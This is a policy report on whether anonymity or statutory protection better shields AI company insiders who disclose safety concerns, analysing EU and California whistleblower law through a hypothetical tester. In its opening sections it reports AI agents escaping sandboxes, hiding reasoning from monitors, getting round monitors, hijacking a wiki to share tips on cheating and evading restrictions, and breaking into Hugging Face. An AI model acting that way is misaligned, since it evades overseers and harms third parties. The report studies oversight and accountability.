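# Anonymous leak channels and whistleblower law for AI company staff: can anonymity make up for weak legal protection?

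## What choices does an AI employee with a safety concern have?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what is known about the dangers of those models comes from tests that the companies run in private. An insider, meaning a current or former employee or contractor with non-public knowledge of a company's work, may therefore learn of a safety problem that nobody outside can see. Telling a manager, an authority, a journalist or the public about it is a disclosure. The company may respond with retaliation, which is dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit, the loss of equity or any other harm it imposes because of the disclosure. Anonymity can shield the insider by keeping the company from finding out who spoke, and so can statutory protection, meaning legislation that forbids retaliation, compensates for it or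 frees the insider from liability.

Few people are in this position. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, estimates that about 15,000 people work at the AI frontier in the United States, about 5,000 of them in research and engineering.

### What insiders can see

Much of what employees know and outsiders don't concerns models that the companies have built but not released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning from the staff who monitored it. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back even when that costs it money, and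 OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases. People outside the companies cannot verify the sources' claims or the companies' replies.

Companies also use such models in their own research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists information about this use that outsiders need but have no standard way to get, including how long the models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. An engineer on the right team could probably provide this information from memory.

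Insiders also know more about incidents. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done things such as escaping a sandbox (a sealed test environment) or trying to get round a monitor, according to Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. Many had not become public. Some of the episodes came from tests in which staff deliberately provoked bad behaviour, and most had caused no known harm in the real world. An outsider who hears only the total cannot tell a provoked failure from a break-in at somebody else's website, but the people reading the logs can.

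Outsiders sometimes find safety problems without an insider's help. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes how researchers searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents found more than 15,000 edits to a German-language wiki. OpenAI's agents had turned the site into a message board, where they traded tips on cheating at tasks and evading restrictions. The edits were public, but they could not show that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept quiet about it. Reuters learned that from two people familiar with the matter. OpenAI responded that it had worked with outside experts in good faith and had disclosed relevant incidents. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) reports that the company later acknowledged its agents had used the wiki.

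Departures from a published safety policy are harder to spot from outside. Such a policy sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anyone can notice when a company rewrites its policy. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, concluded in a report that the largest companies had weakened key commitments (summarised in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). But few people other than the staff responsible will know whether they ran the promised tests before a particular launch.

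Outside evaluators narrow the gap, but on terms the companies set. Charnock and colleagues mention that one member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme that followed appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Outsiders have also exposed incidents themselves. They revealed the wiki episode, and when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face announced the breach before OpenAI did. Koch (2026) criticises OpenAI for this in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. Nolan (2026) therefore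 goes a little too far in concluding, in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. But both episodes came to light because the agents had left traces on other people's machines, which a bad result in an internal test does not do.

### Three kinds of concern

An insider may have seen a breach of the law. California, for instance, requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and to submit summaries of the assessments. A company that knowingly left out a serious risk might well be breaking that law.

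An employee's safety concern may be about a breach of the company's own commitments. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its safety policy. This clearly poses a risk, but it may not break any law.

Or it may be a serious danger that breaks no rule of either sort. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a hypothetical case close to this. A routine internal test shows that a new model, with a little coaxing past its safeguards, will plan and execute cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think anyone could circumvent, misrepresents the test results in public and goes ahead. Bullock and Arnold consider it highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal.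 A prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster, but an employee who had warned a government agency beforehand, and lost her job for it, might have had no legal remedy as the law stood in mid-2025. The prosecutor would arguably have had a weaker case if the company had said nothing about the test instead of misrepresenting the results.

The sorting matters because whistleblower laws have mostly protected only reports of lawbreaking. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls this the most important gap in California's general statute, and newer laws have only partly closed it. Insiders raised the problem in 2024, when current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They described themselves as "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public", as quoted in The Hill's *AI whistleblowers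 warn of dangers, call for transparency*.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes misconduct from "AI safety concerns". OpenAI investigates misconduct, which includes breaking the law or intentionally violating the company's AI safety policies. An AI safety concern, such as a dangerous new capability or a weak safeguard, gets a review to establish whether the right people are making decisions with sufficient information. OpenAI expressly does not treat this review as a formal investigation. The policy also lists failure to comply with the company's own safety framework as an example of an AI safety concern, so a broken commitment can fall into either category, apparently depending on whether someone broke it intentionally.

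### One test report and five possible recipients

Suppose an employee named Judith tests models at a frontier AI company. She has a report showing that a model due for release next month will help an untrained user attack a water utility's control systems. The report includes the exact prompts that got the model to do it, and eleven of her colleagues have read the report. The company is going ahead with the release, and Judith can find no law or company rule against it.

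Whomever she tells, the employee has to decide how far to reveal her identity. In a named disclosure, she openly puts her name to the information. In a confidential disclosure, the recipient knows who she is but promises not to reveal her name. In an anonymous disclosure, even the recipient does not know who she is. People often confuse the last two because the "anonymous sources" in a newspaper are usually confidential sources, whose names the reporter knows and withholds. The insiders who spoke to Mills about unreleased models were presumably confidential sources too. A confidential source relies on the recipient's discretion and ability to resist a court order or a hacker, whereas an anonymous source relies on her own care and the technology she uses.

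Judith would probably start with her manager. Three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter internally, according to AIWI's *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* (2025). Reporting internally makes sense because the company can postpone the release tomorrow, sooner than any outsider could, and her colleagues will understand the report without needing the background explained. If her manager does nothing, she can go higher, in some companies as far as the board, or use an internal hotline. OpenAI's hotline allows anonymous two-way messages, and its compliance staff can pass a concern to a board committee.

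But she would have little anonymity there. Twelve people, including Judith, have read the report. They form the candidate pool, meaning the people who could have been the source given what the company knows about the disclosure. A well-informed complaint about a test is likely to draw suspicion to the person who ran it. Whoever reviews the complaint may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. Many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's channels, and one expected "subtle, indirect consequences", rather than dismissal, from using them. AIWI campaigns on this issue and may hear disproportionately from worried insiders, so its interviews do not show how common such distrust is.

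Judith could also go to a regulator. A disclosure to a public authority competent to receive it is an external report, and she could hand over everything, including the prompts, at much less risk than by going public. The authority can ask the company for more documents and, where legislation gives it the power, impose fines or orders. OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to outside authorities without telling the company first, and names Congress and the California Attorney General's hotline among them. If Judith gives her name in confidence, officials can call her with the questions they will certainly have about a technical document. But nobody has broken a rule, so an agency may agree that her report is alarming and still have nothing to enforce.

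An outside safety organisation cannot compel anybody, but its staff may be able to tell an employee whether the test is sound and whether the danger is as bad as she thinks. For some insiders, such conversations are part of the job. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff see risks before anyone else and rely on outside experts to work out how to address them. OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and the dispute over why suggests that the limits on such conversations are uncertain. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they say that OpenAI punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers, while the company says that they mishandled sensitive information. Other organisations focus more on helping the insider than on assessing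 the model. AIWI, for example, runs an anonymous reporting system and offers advice on operational security.

A journalist can compare Judith's account with those of other insiders, put it to the company and publish the substance without the prompts. This can put pressure on the company and occasionally lead to an admission, but it also alerts the company that somebody has talked. Judith could write to the journalist under a promise of confidentiality, or use a submission tool, which is software for sending documents and messages anonymously. With the tool, the journalist would have to establish that the report is genuine without knowing who sent it. OpenAI's policy lists media leaks as misconduct, and the law in both the EU and the United States generally gives less protection to people who talk to reporters than to people who talk to officials.

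Finally, she could post the report online herself, which is public disclosure, just as publication through the press is. Nobody could withhold the report or ask her to wait, but nobody would check it either. If she posts it without a name, readers can judge it only by the document itself, and the company can call it a fake. The worst risk is that the people most interested in attacking a water utility would get the prompts at the same time as everyone else.

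### Why companies keep secrets

Judith's company would be right to keep her prompts from the public, because they are instructions others could follow. The same goes for some details of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues want companies to reveal far more than they do, but accept that a full description of how a company monitors its models could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the monitoring. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. News of a large training run long before release is valuable to a competitor. News that a company has shifted much of its computing power to internal research could push others to do the same, which a safety-minded insider would not want. Bullock and Arnold favour stronger protection, but warn that too broad a law might let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor without punishment.

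These are reasons to choose carefully whom to tell and how much to say, but they rarely justify telling nobody. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes between a general description of a risk, which companies can usually publish without harming security, and a specific vulnerability, which should go first to those who can fix it. Charnock and colleagues likewise propose publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. They also concede that some of what companies would rather not reveal is merely embarrassing, such as how little human supervision the models receive. A confidentiality agreement that covers everything an employee learns at work makes no such distinctions, and the signatories of the 2024 letter complained that theirs stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the company.

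### The two shields and the binding constraint

Anonymity lowers the chance that the company identifies Judith, and statutory protection lowers the harm to her if it does. Her expected loss is roughly that chance multiplied by that harm, so a large enough reduction in either would make disclosure bearable. Neither reduction is likely to be complete. With only twelve possible sources, the company may still identify her, and back pay awarded three years later would not cover her rent in the meantime.

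Retaliation is not the only thing that might keep Judith quiet. She may doubt her reading of the test, feel loyal to her team, or expect whoever receives her disclosure to do nothing. The binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would most increase disclosure if the others stayed the same. If Judith is convinced that the regulator will ignore her, neither a flawless submission tool nor a flawless statute will persuade her to come forward, and the binding constraint is the regulator. If she would write to a reporter but fears being identified because only eleven other people received the internal report, it is the risk of identification. A colleague who received the same report and has a mortgage and unvested shares might assume that the company will eventually trace any leak, and care only about what it could then do to him. His binding constraint would be weak legal protection. For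 the few thousand people who see such reports, the question is whether the risk of identification or weak legal protection prevents more disclosure, and under what conditions strong anonymity can make up for weak protection, or the reverse.

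## What does EU law protect, and which AI staff does it reach?

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, is the main source of statutory protection for insiders in the EU. It requires member states to pass their own laws meeting a common minimum, and they may go further. An employee who loses her job over a disclosure therefore sues under national law, such as Irish or French law, rather than under the Directive itself. Since August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has brought many AI safety problems within the Directive's scope.

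### Whom the Directive covers, and for what

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work. This includes employees, contractors, shareholders, board members and unpaid trainees, as well as people who have left the company and applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. The company also may not retaliate against a whistleblower's colleagues or relatives. A person who helps with the report has the same protection, but Koivula and Koch point out in a guide for the Future of Life Institute that this applies only to individuals, not to support organisations such as AIWI, which Koch founded.

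A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under EU rules in certain areas, including product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security, or that defeats the purpose of those rules. The law covers reasonable suspicions and information about breaches that are very likely to happen, so an employee does not have to wait until a dangerous product is on sale to report it.

To qualify for protection, an insider must have had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. She keeps her protection even if she was wrong on both counts. Her motives do not affect whether she qualifies under the Directive, but member states must penalise anyone who knowingly reports false information.

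### Where an insider can take a concern

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months after that. The insider may use this channel or go straight to the authority her country has designated, which must also give her feedback within three months, or six if it can justify the delay. Member states must encourage internal reporting first, but only where the company can deal with the problem effectively and the insider sees no risk of retaliation. Article 6(4) gives the same protection to someone who reports to a relevant EU body.

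Article 15 sets stricter conditions for public disclosure. Staff must ordinarily report to an authority first, with or without an earlier internal report, and may go public if nobody has taken appropriate action by the deadline. An ignored internal complaint alone is not enough, although Koivula and Koch's guide reads as if it were.

An insider can go public without waiting if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for instance because the damage would be irreversible. She can also do so if an external report would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because the authority is colluding with the company. Some countries have separate rules for people who speak directly to the press, and Article 15 does not apply to disclosures made under those rules.

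### What the protection consists of

Article 19 bans retaliation in any form. Its examples include dismissal, withheld promotions, bad references, industry-wide blacklisting, psychiatric referrals and financial loss. The last presumably covers an employee's unvested shares. Member states must provide full compensation and, where appropriate, court orders that protect the employee while her case is running (interim relief).

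The reversed burden of proof probably matters most in practice, because companies rarely give a disclosure as the reason for a dismissal. Under Article 21, the employee only has to show that she reported and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the company has to prove that it acted on justified grounds.

The Directive also prevents the company from holding her to a confidentiality agreement, or winning a case against her for defamation or revealing trade secrets, if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. She is also not liable for how she got the information, unless getting it was itself a crime, such as hacking into a colleague's account. Article 24 prevents companies from contracting out of these protections, including through a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration. The confidentiality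 agreements that the signatories of the 2024 open letter complained about could not lawfully stop a protected report in the EU.

EU law requires whoever receives her report to keep her name, and anything from which someone could deduce it, from everyone except the staff authorised to handle reports. The exception is when the law requires disclosure in an investigation or court case, for example so that an accused person can defend themselves. Before disclosing her identity, the authority must normally warn her and explain its reasons in writing.

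### Anonymous sources

Article 6 of the Directive lets each member state decide whether companies and authorities must accept and follow up anonymous reports, so the same report might be investigated in one country and ignored in another. But if a source reports or goes public anonymously and the company later identifies her, she has the same protection as if she had given her name, so an insider in the EU gives up no legal rights by trying anonymity first.

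### How the AI Act came under the Directive

Article 87 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Before that date, infringements of the Act did not as such fall under the Directive.

EU legislators had amended the Act only weeks earlier through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that they left Article 87 and its starting date unchanged. However, they postponed the main obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, so employees can hardly report infringements of those obligations before then.

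The delay matters less to staff at frontier AI companies, because the rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyber offence.

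Judith could find no law against her company's release, but in the EU, releasing a model like hers without adequate safeguards may well breach the duty to address cyber risks. Koivula and Koch give the similar example of an employee who reports that a company has not secured a powerful model against cyberattacks. So fewer of the dangers that an insider can see fall outside the law in the EU than it first appears.

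### The AI Office's whistleblower tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a reporting channel for insiders in November 2025. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems that the AI Office supervises. That includes employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous, and a secure inbox lets the AI Office ask them questions without learning who they are. Other people can complain through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but they have to give their names and contact details.

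The AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to tell the insider within fourteen whether it has the authority to handle the case. It should give feedback on its actions within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three designated staff members receive all reports and need the insider's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI advised on the channel and thinks well of it, but acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

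For about eight months, an insider who used the tool had anonymity but no assured protection against retaliation. The Commission warned insiders in its FAQ that the law did not yet protect them from retaliation for breaking a non-disclosure agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes this warning. Pingen describes confidentiality as the primary safeguard during this period.

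This was close to a natural experiment on whether anonymity can make up for weak law, so figures on how many people used the tool before and after August 2026 would be very useful. The Commission does not appear to have published any. Member states must send it yearly statistics on the reports their authorities receive, but the Directive puts no such duty on the AI Office. Even a sharp rise in use after August would be hard to interpret, because the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on the same day and insiders might have been waiting for those.

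AIWI argued at the time that the gap was smaller than it looked, because the AI Act is a product-safety law and the Directive already covered product safety. The Directive's wording gives this argument only limited support. The annex defines product safety by referring to particular laws and lists of laws, and legislators do not appear to have added the AI Act to them. Article 87 would also have been largely unnecessary if the Directive had already covered infringements of the Act.

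AIWI makes a better, more modest argument that many infringements of the AI Act would also break an older law. An employee who reported that her company was unlawfully training a model on personal data could have relied on the Directive's coverage of privacy. An employee who reported that a model would help people carry out cyberattacks would have found it harder to claim protection.

### Dangers that break no EU rule

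The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. This need not rule out protection for Judith, since her complaint is about a release a month away and her test is only the evidence for it. But it may well rule out protection for someone who worries about a model the company keeps for its own use, like the ones Mills's sources described as difficult to contain. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether a report about risks arising only from such use would qualify. The same uncertainty affects what companies must report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside it.

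The uncertainty partly helps the insider. She needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information falls within the Directive's scope, and that belief is easier to defend when lawyers disagree about the scope. An insider who has taken advice and concluded that the Act applies could keep her protection even if a court later disagreed.

Someone who knows that the danger is lawful has no such argument. Suppose a company drops a safety test that it had promised to run but that no EU rule requires. An employee may find this alarming, but she would struggle to call it a breach. She could still use the AI Office's tool, because it also welcomes information about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", in the wording that AIWI quotes. But like everyone who used the tool before August 2026, she would have only her anonymity to protect her.

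Staff who object to defence work get little help either. The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military or national security purposes, and the Directive does not override rules protecting classified information.

### The employee in San Francisco

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An engineer in San Francisco may therefore know of an infringement of EU law, and AIWI confirms that she can report it through the AI Office's tool. But EU law will not protect her if her employer dismisses her for reporting it.

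The Directive has no article on territorial scope. Koivula and Koch interpret it as applying only where EU law governs the working relationship. On this view, it covers someone who works in the EU on a foreign contract or elsewhere on an EU contract, regardless of citizenship. Most of the AI company staff this report concerns meet neither condition. Thousands work in the United States, and Google DeepMind's London staff are also outside the EU.

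AIWI compares the arrangement to that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which takes tips from all over the world but cannot protect the people who send them. About a fifth of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the United States, so some people will report to a foreign regulator that cannot protect their jobs. But the SEC pays rewards, as AIWI notes, and the AI Office does not.

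Employees inside the EU may also struggle to recover some of the pay they lose through retaliation. Someone in Dublin might get her salary from an Irish subsidiary and her shares from the American parent company, under a contract governed by California law. If she lost the shares because of a protected report, the Directive would probably entitle her to compensation, but she could have trouble collecting it from the parent.

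### National laws and a small AI Office

According to Koivula and Koch, all member states had passed laws to implement the Directive by July 2025, but the Commission had not yet confirmed that these laws complied. A 2024 Commission report had found that several of them needed improvement in the breaches they covered and their protection against retaliation. Countries also differ in how far they restrict public disclosure, and some authorities do not accept anonymous reports. When Koivula and Koch wrote, before August 2026, member states had not yet added the AI Act to their whistleblower laws, and Ireland had not designated a body to receive disclosures about AI.

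Help for whistleblowers also varies. In Belgium, a public institute offers psychological support and financial assistance with legal costs. The Directive makes such financial assistance optional.

Koivula and Koch expected that insiders would get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case on to Brussels. They wrote this before the AI Office had its tool. Under Article 6(4), an insider now seems to lose little by going to the AI Office directly. But the Directive's duty of confidentiality binds national authorities, while the AI Office has accepted the same standard voluntarily, as AIWI explains. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so a slow national authority does less harm than it would in an area like food safety. National courts matter more, because the AI Office cannot reinstate an employee who has been fired.

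The AI Office can demand documents and access to models, and the Commission can fine companies, but the Office has few staff. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the number in its evaluation unit at 36, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* put the number working on AI safety at 40. The Office still sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. An insider who doubts that anyone would act on her report will probably find these inquiries more reassuring than Article 87.

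### Judith in Dublin

Suppose Judith works in her company's Dublin office on an Irish contract, and the company will release the model in the EU in four weeks. She sends her test report to the AI Office anonymously through the tool. She has good grounds to believe the report is accurate because she ran the test. She has also taken advice and believes the release would breach the company's duty to address cyber risks. Article 6(4) protects her as if she had reported to an Irish authority, and her confidentiality agreement does not remove that protection.

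Judith should know within about three weeks whether the AI Office will take the case. If it does, it can ask the company for documents, but under Article 91 of the AI Act, a formal request must state its purpose and specify the information required. If the AI Office asks for the results of this particular test, the company can work out that one of twelve people has probably talked. The office could protect Judith by asking for all the company's cyber tests, but its small staff would have more to read.

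The four weeks pass and the company releases the model. The AI Office has told Judith only that it has the authority to handle the case. She considers going to a newspaper, but under the ordinary route she would have to wait until the three months are up, or possibly six, while the model stays on sale.

Even then, a report to the AI Office may not count as the earlier external report that Article 15 refers to, because the Directive defines external reports as reports to national authorities. A court would probably treat the AI Office as equivalent to a national authority, since Article 6(4) does so for other purposes. Judith could reduce the doubt by sending the same report to Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, if that office will accept it anonymously.

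Her better argument is that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. Anyone can now use the model, an attack on a water supply could do irreversible harm, and she has a test result to support her. The company would reply that it had added safeguards and that nobody had attacked anything. It is hard to predict which side an Irish court would take, because the Directive has covered the AI Act only since August. Her case would be weaker if she argued only that the AI Office was small and slow, because the Directive's examples of a hopeless external report are more serious, such as a risk that somebody will destroy the evidence. If she gives the newspaper her exact prompts, the company can also say that she disclosed more than was necessary to reveal a breach.

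If the company concludes that she was the source and dismisses her, citing poor performance, her anonymity does not count against her in law, but it does make her case harder to prove. She has to establish that she made the report before the burden of proof shifts to the company, and the AI Office never had her name. If she still has access to the secure inbox, she can show the court the messages. The company may claim that it never knew who the source was and so cannot have been punishing her, but it would still have to prove justified grounds for the dismissal.

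In Paris the Directive's minimum would be the same, but a French court would apply a French statute, and she could turn to the Défenseur des droits, an independent authority that supports whistleblowers. In either city the company's best defence might be to admit that it dismissed her over the newspaper story. Her report to the AI Office is protected either way, but her disclosure to the newspaper is protected only if she satisfied Article 15. If the court finds that she went to the press too early, the company will argue that it dismissed her for that unprotected disclosure and not for her report to the AI Office.

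## What does US law protect, and does it cover talking to the press?

In Dublin, the company would have to prove that it had justified grounds for dismissing Judith, but in San Francisco it ordinarily needs none. Most American employment is at will, so either side can end it at any time, for any reason or none, unless a law forbids the particular reason. Judith would therefore need a law that forbids dismissing her for a disclosure on this subject to this recipient.

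No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has legislated industry by industry, and LawAI, a legal research institute, gives railways and food manufacturing as examples. Judges have also created a rule that an employer may not fire someone for a reason that violates a clearly established public policy. The rule sometimes covers whistleblowing, but it varies so much between states that even a lawyer will struggle to predict the result. The First Amendment doesn't protect private-sector whistleblowers from their employers either, because it restrains only the government.

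### California's general law

Most people who work on frontier models are in California, where section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code provides the basic protection for employees in every industry. Under the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employee may tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate about anything she has reasonable cause to believe violates a federal, state or local rule. She does not have to report internally first. The employer may not punish her for reporting, or because it believes she has reported or might report. It also may not punish an employee because a relative blew the whistle, which is useful in the Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI.

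An employee who wins her case can recover damages and legal fees, plus a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. California also presumes retaliation if the employer acts against her within 90 days of the report, although the employer can rebut this (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, written for AIWI and a think tank called CARMA, puts the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported figures. The maximum penalty for one violation is therefore less than a week's pay. Damages matter far more, but roughly half of the pay is equity, and courts have not settled when a dismissed employee can recover unvested shares.

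The section does not cover contractors, although frontier companies often use them for safety evaluations. It also does not apply to action against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company could try to use this exemption against someone who gave the authorities a confidential test report, so it may be safer to describe a violation than to hand over the documents. The section protects only reports of lawbreaking, so it does not protect Judith.

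### What SB 53 added

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It helps whistleblowers largely by putting new duties on companies, because an employee can report a breach of any of them as a violation of law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

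Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of these duties to the authorities, whatever her job. Before 2026, an employee who knew that her company had skipped a test it had promised to run might have had only a broken promise to report. If the promise is in a large developer's framework, she can now report a violation of state law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes expanding what staff can report as the act's major success. But in January 2026, LawAI could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies have probably crossed the computing threshold since, but an employee who does not work on training may not know whether hers has.

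SB 53 also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only when they come from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to qualify, and a broad reading could include everyone in information security. A narrow reading might include only the part of the safety team that deals with catastrophic risk. Employees whose status is unclear may have to go to court to learn whether they are covered.

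The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A covered employee with reasonable cause to believe such a danger is specific and substantial may report it to the California Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee who can investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

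Judith tests models for dangerous capabilities, so she is almost certainly a covered employee, but her warning probably falls outside SB 53. Her model helps a person attack a water utility, and the act counts expert help to a human attacker only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, no matter how many people fall ill. The risk could qualify if the model attacked the utility on its own. Her lawyer might argue that tampering with treatment chemicals amounts to releasing a chemical weapon, but she would risk her job by relying on that argument.

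Even for the right kind of danger, the threshold is hard to apply. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents might not either. The employee needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but she still has to estimate the number of deaths, and few people can do that with any confidence for a new capability.

If the company retaliates, the remedies are fairly strong. The employee must first show that her disclosure contributed to the company's action, which is harder for her than under the EU Directive. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. She can also ask for a court order to protect her during the case. The judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and an appeal does not suspend the order.

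### The anonymous channel inside the company

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report catastrophic risks and breaches of the act anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. This quarterly sharing makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint.

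LawAI thinks that other employees can most likely use the channel to report lawbreaking, but a company might try to keep them out. That would leave fewer people who could have written a report, making sources easier to identify, and SB 53 does not expressly stop a company from trying to find out who wrote. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who was sincere but had weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the act.

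SB 53 itself does not require the Attorney General to accept anonymous reports or keep a source's name confidential. The public cannot obtain employees' reports through records requests, but the Attorney General may share them with the Governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, officials must consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the law does not require them to consider the risk of revealing the source's identity. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised information about these reports every year, which may give the first official indication of how many AI staff in California use the law.

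### The fight over the late amendments

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the Governor signed the bill, narrowed this to covered employees. A California Assembly analysis warned at the time that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, later found early supporters who regretted the result. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, said the narrower definition threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy complained that employees could not know in advance whether the law would protect them.

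Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He told the paper that if the protections covered too many people, more people might use them unfairly, and that he took the companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, could not recall the details of the late changes, but he argued that the law was a bold step because it was the first he knew of to protect people who reported a safety practice that might not break any law.

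That is wrong as a general claim. According to the paper, laws covering aviation, cars, railways and Californian healthcare already protected such warnings. Wiener's claim is much easier to defend if limited to statutes written for AI. The change does give safety staff in California new protection, because section 1102.5 doesn't cover them when the danger they report breaks no law.

The critics also overstate their case in places. Under SB 53, any employee may report a breach of the act before anyone is hurt. The Public Press reports that, outside the catastrophic scenario, the act protects employees only after someone has been hurt. This seems to confuse the definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly does require harm, with what staff may disclose. However, the amendments left most staff without protection when they warn about dangers that break no law. Luskin (2025), in *California's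 New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, gives the act credit for requiring companies to tell employees about their rights.

### Dangers to investors and to the government

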